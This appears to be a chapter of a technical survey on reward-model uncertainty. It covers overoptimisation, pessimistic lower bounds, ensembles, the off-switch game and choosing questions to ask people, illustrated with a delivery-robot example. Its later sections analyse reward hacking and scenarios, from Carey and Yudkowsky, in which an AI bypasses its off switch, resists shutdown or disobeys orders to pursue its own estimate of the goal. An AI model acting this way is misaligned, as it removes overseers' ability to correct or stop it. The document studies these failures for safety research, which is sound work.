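Some models predict a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed that the losses proposed for training such models give no incentive to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no meaningful loss of this type seems to exist. PURM's normal distribution over margins is in effect a distribution over preference probabilities, so this problem appears to apply to it. Ensembles and the Bayesian head avoid it because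 they derive their uncertainty from starting values or a prior, but their estimates then depend on those choices.

PURM does not use s directly as its uncertainty. Sun and colleagues measure how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The uncertainty of an answer is the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other answers. They argue that an answer with a wide distribution can still be clearly better or worse than the rest, and this measure worked better than s when they trained a policy. However, an answer that the model greatly overrates would overlap very little with the others, so it would look almost certain. If two distributions both have a spread of 1, their overlap falls from 1 when their means are equal to about 0.000004 when their means differ by 10.

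In one test, Sun and colleagues reversed varying shares of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose as the share approached 50% and fell beyond it, when most labels showed the reversed preference. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models did not follow this pattern. This is good evidence that PURM detects aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble should not be expected to detect it, because its members can all agree that a vote is close to even.

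In another test, PURM had higher uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's disagreement was about the same everywhere. Sun and colleagues interpret PURM's result as epistemic uncertainty. But they calculated overlap among answers within each dataset, so PURM's measured uncertainty on mathematics, for example, could be higher just because the answers had similar mean scores, even if the spreads were unchanged. With spreads of 1, two answers overlap by 0.14 if their means differ by 4, and by 0.88 if their means differ by 1. Reporting the spreads separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

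The ensemble's failure in this test also conflicts with Lou and colleagues' finding that the members of their ensemble disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs. The two studies used different ensemble members, labels and inputs, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Recent work on learned spreads uses data that measure disagreement directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests its models on datasets in which several people judged each comparison, so predicted spreads can be compared with actual disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty, estimating the aleatoric part from repeated human ratings and the epistemic part from disagreement within an ensemble. It assumes that the error in the reward never exceeds some function of the two. If the raters and the ensemble members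 all shared a mistake, both measures would be low and the assumption would fail.

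## Choosing by the lower bound: pessimistic use of a learned reward

The delivery robot stayed on route C because it ranked routes by their average reward, even though the reward's weight on children was very uncertain. The most studied alternative is pessimism, which ranks options by a lower confidence bound, meaning the estimated reward minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

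Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and a reward model scores each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 points above the average, and all of that lead is error. The top score will tend to be an overestimate even if the reward model is unbiased, with errors that average out to zero.

Now suppose that 50 of the answers resemble many that people judged, so the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 50 resemble none, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. The highest-scoring answer will almost always come from the second group, with a score about 6.7 points too high. Maximising an estimated reward therefore tends to select the options with the least data.

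Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller reward models to most of the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

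The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward follows

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d),

where α measures the initial gain and β measures how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

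Random error explains only part of the pattern. If the errors are normal and independent of true quality, which is also normal, an answer's expected lead in true quality is a fixed share of its lead in score:

share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

If quality and scoring error have equal variances, an answer that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 1.5 points better, but more optimisation would still improve quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in quality to a change in the relation between score and quality outside the training data, for example where longer answers stop being better.

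Rafailov and colleagues later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

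They also derived a limit for a simplified problem in which answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The formula also suggests optimising up to a value of K that grows with the logarithm of M.

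For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human votes or by training a policy.

### The best worst case

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out when pessimism succeeds. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method first fits the weights ŵ to the votes with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then builds the set of all weights w that the data allow:

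(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ f²

The matrix Σ is the simplified matrix H of the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*, divided by the number of votes. The set is narrower in directions where the compared options differed more often. The radius f is large enough for the set to contain the true weights with a chosen probability.

Finally, the method finds the lowest reward that any weights in the set give each policy, and chooses the policy for which this lowest reward is highest. Apart from a limit on the size of the weights, the lowest reward is

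lower bound = ŵ·z − f × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

where z is the policy's average features minus those of a reference option. The reference is needed for the same reason as in Lavaland, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. Up to a scaling factor, the square root is the Bayesian head's uncertainty.

They prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

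√(k/n) × √(z*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z*),

where k is the number of features, n is the number of votes and z* is the value of z for the best policy. (The full bound has a further term for the chosen probability.) The coverage condition is that the second square root stays bounded, which means that the comparisons must be informative about the features of the best policy. They don't have to be informative about the bad ones.

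This is a much weaker requirement than covering every option, because a pessimistic system needs good data on only one good option. A system that maximises the estimate can fail if it overrates a single option. If the data do not cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds relative to any policy they do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when coverage is good, no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

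Their example of the plain fit failing has four actions and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. All the votes compare actions 1 and 2 except the last, which compares actions 2 and 3. Action 3 is better, but under the Bradley-Terry model a voter still picks action 2 about 27% of the time. The table shows what happens if the last vote goes to action 2, there are 10,000 votes in total, and the fit gets the second weight exactly right. For simplicity, its lower bounds are 1.64 standard errors below the fitted rewards.

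| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.8 or less |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.9 or less |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

One unlucky vote pushes the first weight as high as the method permits, so the plain fit chooses action 1, which is one point worse than action 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the plain fit's expected loss stays above 0.1 however many votes people cast on actions 1 and 2, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks towards zero.

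A pessimistic system can choose an option that people never judged, as it does here with action 4. The thousands of votes on two bad actions determined the second weight precisely enough to show that action 4 is better than action 3. The data need to cover an option's features, but they can do so even if the option itself is new.

The radius f has to be larger than an ordinary 95% bound would require. If an engineer computed a separate 95% bound for each of 1,000 options, about 50 would be too high, and choosing the option with the highest bound would tend to pick one of these. With the larger radius, all the bounds hold at once when the true weights lie inside the set. But the penalty then grows with the square root of the number of features, which makes the method very cautious for a large embedding.

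The theory is also harder to apply when the features are not fixed. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and their error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that more data does not remove.

### The delivery robot keeps to route A

The delivery robot can apply the rule with route A as the reference. Route C's lead over A is 6.6 points with a standard deviation of about 10, so its one-sided 95% lower bound is 6.6 − 1.64 × 10, or about −10. Route A's lead over itself is 0, and route B is worse, so the robot stays with A.

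This caution can make the robot choose the worse route. Under the same prior, route C has a 75% chance of being better. If people don't mind robots near children, the robot gives up 6.6 points on every delivery by avoiding route C. Because it never takes that route, its own deliveries produce no evidence that could correct the mistake. This caution is easier to justify when the possible harm is serious or irreversible than when a bad choice can be noticed and reversed the next day.

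The robot's caution also depends on uncertainty that the votes did not determine. If the prior for the weight on children had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 10, the lower bound would be about 1.7 and the robot would take route C. If the engineers had not recorded children, the uncertainty after a hundred votes would be about 1 and the lower bound about 5. A robot can follow the pessimistic rule exactly and still drive past the children if its uncertainty estimate is too small.

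### Ensembles with a penalty for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested pessimism in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold reward came from a public model with 7 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

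Suppose the five models score one answer at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and all score another at 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 1. The second also ranks higher if we subtract half the variance from the mean, because the first answer's variance is 2, which lowers its score from 3 to 2, while the second's stays at 2.5.

The main best-of-n experiment used reward models with 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three kinds of ensemble improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When 25% of the labels were reversed to imitate disagreement between people, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, choosing by the mean still led to overoptimisation, but choosing by either of the two pessimistic rules did not.

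The pessimistic rules also kept the policy closer to answers on which the reward models agreed. During reinforcement learning on noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when the training objective penalised variance.

Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that the plain mean usually did about as well as more cautious combinations. The amount of search may explain part of the difference, since they chose among at most 64 answers. Coste and colleagues also used the gold reward to define what counts as good, so their experiments cannot reveal a flaw that the gold model rewards but people would dislike.

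Taking the lowest score does not protect the policy when every reward model overrates the answer, so it would not have prevented the lists and long summaries that all of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models scored too highly.

Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points to this problem and looks for an uncertainty estimate that engineers can add to a reward model they have already trained.

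### Ten scores for one answer

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The models gave different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. On four sets of questions from RewardBench, the average variance of the ten scores was above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the scores of the accepted and rejected answers also varied from model to model, so the models' scores differed by more than a constant offset.

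The ten models are less independent than this suggests because they are linear heads on one frozen language model. They therefore have the same blind spots as the small heads in *RewardUQ*.

Banerjee and Gopalan leave an answer's score unchanged, unlike a lower bound, and multiply its KL penalty by the variance, so that the policy moves less on answers about which the reward models disagree. Suppose two answers start out equally likely. The first has an estimated reward of 2 and a variance of 1, and the second has a reward of 4 and a variance of 4. With τ = 1, the second answer ends up with a probability of 88% under a plain penalty and 41% under the weighted one. An uncertain answer that looks bad also keeps more of its starting probability than under a plain penalty.

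In their main experiment, GPT-2, a small and old language model, continued the openings of film reviews, and a larger reward model judged the results. The experiment appears again in Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, with more training runs and rather different results:

| Version | Training | Policies | Mean reward | Variance between policies |
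|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | plain | 40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 2024 | variance-aware | 40 | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| 2025 | plain | 80 | 0.31 | 0.076 |
| 2025 | variance-aware | 80 | 0.34 | 0.012 |

The starting model scored 0.19 in the 2024 version. In that version, variance-aware training lost most of the improvement that plain training achieved, while in the 2025 version it lost none. Banerjee and colleagues report that 5% of the variance-aware policies ended up below the starting policy, compared with 29% of the plain ones. But if the 2024 scores are roughly normally distributed, they imply about 39% for variance-aware training and 27% for plain training. Both versions support the claim that variance-aware training gives more consistent results, but only the 2025 version supports the claim that it is less likely to make a model worse.

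The 2025 paper also used language models as judges. Each judge gave a range for how a diverse population would rate a text's aesthetic value, and training used a random score from that range. Variance-aware training again reduced the share of policies that did worse than the starting one, for example from 36% to 7% with Mistral 7B as the policy and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. However, these experiments treated the midpoint of the judge's own range as the true reward, so they did not test the effect of systematic errors by the judge, which are more dangerous than random noise.

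### Traps and invented annotators

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (UARD), from 2026, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it:

score = estimated value / (1 + λ × (a × model disagreement + b × annotator disagreement))

Model disagreement is the spread of five estimates of an action's long-run value, and annotator disagreement is the spread of three ratings of its reward. The constants λ, a and b set the size of the discount.

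In one test, a program moved around a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that also gave points but that the designer wanted it to avoid. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learning method visited the traps about 4,290 times, while UARD visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. In a separate comparison on a grid of the same size, the standard method made 141 visits and UARD made 10, or 92.9% fewer, so the percentage reduction was more consistent than the number of visits.

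UARD's mean reward was only 1.23, compared with 166 for the standard method. The paper attributes the low reward to avoiding traps, but UARD may have been safe partly because it achieved little. A program that avoided the traps and regularly reached the goal should have earned more.

The annotators were also simulated by a program that produced all three ratings, so the program's author decided where they would disagree. The experiment is evidence that the discount can use disagreement as a warning when it exists, but it does not show that real people would disagree about the traps.

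Another weakness of division, which subtraction avoids, is that it moves every score towards zero, lowering positive scores but raising negative ones. If one action is known with certainty to be worth −6 and another has an uncertain estimate of −10, dividing the uncertain estimate by 2 raises it to −5, so that action now ranks higher. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers a score only when the estimated value is positive, so the rule's effect depends on where the designer sets zero.

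### How a KL penalty differs

A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in language-model training, also discourages the policy from over-optimising the learned reward. But it penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, regardless of how well human judgements support the new behaviour.

Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking routes A and B 49.5% of the time each and route C 1% of the time. Using the fitted rewards of 4.4, 2.2 and 11.0, the table shows where each rule leads:

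| Rule | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 6% | 1% | 93% |
| KL penalty, τ = 10 | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| Lower bound | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The weak penalty lets the robot move almost entirely to the route nobody judged. The strong penalty keeps it off that route, but also prevents it from learning much from the votes on A and B, where nine people in ten preferred A. The lower bound treats the move to the unjudged route and the shift toward A differently because the data support only the shift toward A.

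Zhu and colleagues regard their theory as a justification for KL penalties. Such a penalty works better when people have judged the kinds of answers the starting policy gives. If the starting policy often did something nobody had judged, the penalty would not protect against it.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

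One clear advantage of the KL penalty is that it needs no uncertainty estimate. If five reward models all overrate lists, the lower bound can overrate them too, but the KL penalty still limits how quickly the policy shifts toward lists.

Coste and colleagues got the best results by combining pessimistic rules with a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the rest, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was significantly lower.

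## Asking a person: the off-switch game and chosen comparisons

A delivery robot that ranks routes by their lower bounds stays on route A and never learns whether people mind it driving past children. It could ask someone, but whether it expects asking to help, and which question it picks, depend on its estimate of its own uncertainty.

### Act, stop or let a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest version of this choice. A robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot has no interests of its own and tries to maximise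 the value to the person.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is better. A robot that decides alone has to choose before it learns U, and the most it can expect is the larger of U's mean and 0. The value of deferring is the difference:

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For example, if U is equally likely to be 3 or −1, acting alone is worth 1 on average. Deferring is worth 1.5, because the person blocks the action when U is −1, so the gain from deferring is 0.5. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

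For a normal belief with a positive mean μ and standard deviation s, the formula becomes

value of deferring = s × φ(μ/s) − μ × Φ(−μ/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 0.00000001. The second robot still has a reason to wait, but any cost of asking outweighs it. The original game makes asking free, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that its main results need this assumption, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022.

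The formula doesn't include the action's true value. Suppose the second robot's designers set its standard deviation too low, and the actual standard deviation of U across many such actions is 2. Deferring would gain 0.40 per action on average, but the robot still calculates a gain of 0.00000001. If asking subtracts a hundredth of a point, the robot acts alone every time, including the 31% of cases in which the action does harm.

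The delivery robot can make the same mistake. Route C leads route A by 6.6 points with a standard deviation of about 10, so letting a person choose between them gains about 1.5 points on average. If the engineers had not recorded children, the standard deviation after a hundred votes would be about 1, and the robot would estimate the gain at three trillionths of a point. The person's objection to route C could be just as strong in both cases.

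### Russell's case for uncertain machines

Stuart Russell, one of the game's authors, has built a general proposal for AI on this result. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the field has gone wrong by designing machines to pursue fixed objectives, since people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist interference, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving that objective. Russell proposes three principles instead: the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

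Uncertainty about the reward can change what a machine that maximises expected reward should do if the machine may get more evidence. It can then choose different actions after different answers, so the average reward is not enough to describe its choice. Russell accepts that uncertainty makes no difference when nothing can resolve it, as in the lava example.

Waiting helps the robot only if the person's response is evidence about whether the action is good. If the off switch were as likely to be triggered for a good action as for a bad one, as it might be by a lightning strike, waiting would never beat the better of acting and stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and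 the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that deferring also depends on how well the person chooses. They model an imperfect person who allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, this person wrongly blocks an action worth 1 point 27% of the time. The table gives the value of deferring for the two robots with a mean of 1:

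| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Rational person | Person with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.00000001 | −0.26 |

The uncertain robot still gains from asking an imperfect person. The confident robot now expects to lose by it, even when asking is free.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and may disobey them. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences and then does what seems best. They prove that if its model of the person is right, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. The drawback is that it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

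The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models had missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made robots more obedient and did little harm, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

The three delivery routes show why a missing feature leads to disobedience. If the robot knows only each route's distance from cars, a positive weight on distance makes C the best route and a negative weight makes B the best. No weight makes A the single best route, so an order to take A looks like a mistake to the robot. If the robot also records children, it can explain the order as coming from someone who dislikes driving near them strongly enough to prefer A.

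Orders that no weights can explain are therefore a sign that the model is incomplete. Milli and colleagues check for this by having the robot obey the first ten orders and count how many its model could have led it to follow. If the share is clearly below 100%, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this improved results when features were missing and, after the first ten orders, did not worsen them when no features were missing. The check depends on the person giving an order that no weights can explain, and on the robot estimating the reward with a method that makes it follow a first order whenever some weights can explain that order.

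### Uncertain about the wrong thing

A robot can be properly uncertain about everything in its model and still have no reason to accept shutdown. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a small game. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, in which a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.)

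The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. It still gives each value of θ a probability of one half, but the risky option now appears to be worth either 2 or 54, so nothing the person reveals about θ can make the safe option look better.

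In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with θ = 1, the robot takes the risky option and the person loses 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases. Since no other case gains the person more than 2 points, no strategy can leave the person better off on average. Adding an off switch does not change this, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch helps, because the person can then order the safe option and shut the robot down if it goes ahead with the risky one. This arrangement yields 0.9 points on average. But the faulty robot will bypass the point where the switch works if it finds a way, because it expects shutdown to reduce its reward.

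The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the whole reward model being free of errors. Programmers would have much less to get right if the mechanism only needed one small, verified module to be correct. The objection seems strong against using reward uncertainty as the only safeguard, but not against using it alongside a switch that the robot cannot avoid.

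### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a broader objection on this point in *Fully updated deference*.

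Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. If it acts on a guess, it scores 10 points when the guess is right and 0 otherwise, an average of 3.3. If it lets people switch it off, they score 5 points on their own, whichever goal is right. It therefore prefers being switched off to guessing. But it could also refuse to be switched off, watch people until it knows the right goal, and then score 10. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

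Making the AI unable to learn from people does not solve the problem. If the AI can learn nothing from people's behaviour about which goal is right, it also has little reason to think they would pursue that goal better than it would. The AI averages over any uncertainty that remains at the end, so it behaves as if it had a fixed objective.

Rohin Shah, in a newsletter about Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, replies that this is dangerous only if the AI's beliefs about human preferences are wrong. An AI that had learned correctly would know, for example, that people do not want to be killed. Russell's answer in the book is that a machine should never give any possible preference a probability of zero. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complex ones when the simple ones don't explain people's behaviour well. Shah thinks this could work in principle but doubts the computation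 is feasible, and adds that people's preferences change over time.

Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones at the start. He added that people might object even to the action "keep observing", so an uncertain AI would ask before doing it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write to settle on a goal far from what people value.

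The two therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI's model of human preferences could be wrong in a way that evidence would not correct. This can clearly happen on a small scale. A delivery robot that doesn't record children has in effect given zero probability to the possibility that people dislike it driving near them, and further votes on A and B only make it more confident. Russell's rule is hard to follow in practice because nobody chose that zero. It is an open question whether a much more capable system would find such gaps for itself.

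### What the person cannot see

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. A program for deleting the files is written for either the old version or the new one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

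| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer on version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which program it has. On version 1.0, running the program is worth −1 on average, so the person says no. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person says yes. Always asking therefore averages 1 point. The two do better if the AI runs old-version programs without asking and asks only about new-version ones, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 points. The AI then sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

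If the AI could tell the person everything it had observed, the person could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the AI send a limited message, can make the AI ask the person less often.

Later work has changed other parts of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person send a message about their preferences, with a penalty for sending it, and allows for imperfect reasoning. It criticises an earlier reformulation, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), because the robot there does not learn what the person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown. It argues that, besides uncertainty, safety requires incomplete preferences and a scale of value on which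 no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds a limit on what a robot can infer from a person's action, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the action is the only good one under the person's true goal but one of two equally good ones under another goal. If the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely and expects the person to choose between equally good actions with equal probability, seeing the action raises its probability for the true goal only to two-thirds. The paper therefore studies people who choose actions partly to teach the robot, and robots that take this into account when interpreting those actions.

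Other researchers want deference that does not rely on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent several separate objectives, ranked by priority, including one for keeping its off switch working. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human intervention as a disadvantage to any agent that considers its goal settled, whatever the goal is. It also discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could reward deference directly. The game has also become more practical. *The Oversight Game* cites AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that learned to assist people in Minecraft while allowing for more than 10^400 possible goals.

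### How much a question can teach

In the off-switch game, the system can ask a person only whether to go ahead. A system that learns a reward from comparisons has many comparisons it could ask about, but people will answer only a few. To choose among them, it usually estimates how much it would learn about the reward from each answer.

The measure needs a number for how uncertain an answer is. If one option has a probability p of winning, the entropy of the answer is

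H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question is then

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer if the reward were known),

where the average runs over the posterior. The first term counts all the uncertainty about the answer. The second counts the part that would remain even if the system knew the reward, because people are inconsistent. Subtracting it leaves the part that comes from not knowing the reward, which is the epistemic part. A pair that has already split a thousand people evenly has an entropy of 1 bit but an information gain close to 0, so a system that chose questions by entropy alone would keep asking about it.

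We can work this out for the delivery robot after a hundred votes on A and B, with the earlier prior of standard deviation 10 for the weight on children:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the weights were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, once more | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.007 |
| A or C, for the first time | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The robot learns about 90 times as much from the first question about C as from another question about B. If the person chooses A, the probability that C is the better route falls from 75% to 9%, and C's expected lead from 6.6 points to about −5.7. Even a robot that ranks routes by their average reward would then switch to A. If the person chooses C, the probability that C is better rises to 97%. One well-chosen question can therefore largely settle whether C is better than A, which ten thousand more votes on A and B could not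 do. The robot can ask it without being sent past the children.

The size of the effect depends on the prior. A real person could also make a mistake, so the robot should ask more than once before relying on the answer.

### Sixty questions and 200 directions

Calculating information gain requires samples from the posterior, but a neural network has too many parameters to compute the posterior exactly. Engineers usually train an ensemble instead and ask about the pairs on which its members disagree most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a faster alternative that tracks uncertainty in only a few directions.

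Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and records how its parameters change. It picks out the main directions of change, 200 in most of the experiments, and then adjusts the network only along those. This keeps the calculation small, because a normal distribution over 5,000 parameters needs a covariance matrix with 25 million entries, while one over 200 directions needs 40,000. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, revises the distribution. Each update uses only the newest answer, so the system does not have to retrain on the old ones.

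Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks from the D4RL benchmark, which include running, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. Each method was limited to 60 questions about pairs of short recordings. A program answered them using the true reward and the Bradley-Terry model. On average across the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than an ensemble, dropout and two other Bayesian methods. It ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest method.

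They also compared ways of choosing questions. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods, so choosing questions by a poor measure of their value can be worse than choosing them at random.

The gains did not lead to better policies. Policies trained on rewards from the different active methods all performed about equally well, and either roughly matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from several human annotators, none of the methods predicted the labels well. They attribute this to disagreement between the annotators, which a single normal distribution cannot represent. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

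### UBP2 and the value of optimism

Zhou and Biyik chose questions from a fixed collection of recordings, so their system could not ask about behaviour that nobody had recorded. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, let the system produce new behaviour to ask about. Their robot trains ensembles that predict the reward, the effects of its actions and the long-term value of a situation. It then plans movements by maximising

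predicted reward + multiples of the three ensembles' uncertainty.

This is optimism, the reverse of the lower bound. Under an optimistic rule, uncertainty about children would make route C more attractive, because driving it might teach the robot something. The robot also chooses its questions optimistically, preferring pairs of recordings whose predicted reward is high but highly uncertain. When it has used up its questions, it stops exploring and follows the policy it has learned.

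The experiments used ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a drawer and hammering a nail. The number of questions varied by task and followed earlier studies, and a program again answered them from the true reward. The table gives average success rates over a million steps of training, so it favours methods that learn quickly:

| Method | All ten tasks | Opening a drawer | Hammering |
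|---|---|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% | 77.7% | 29.9% |
| The same method without optimism | 62.6% | 43.7% | 14.8% |
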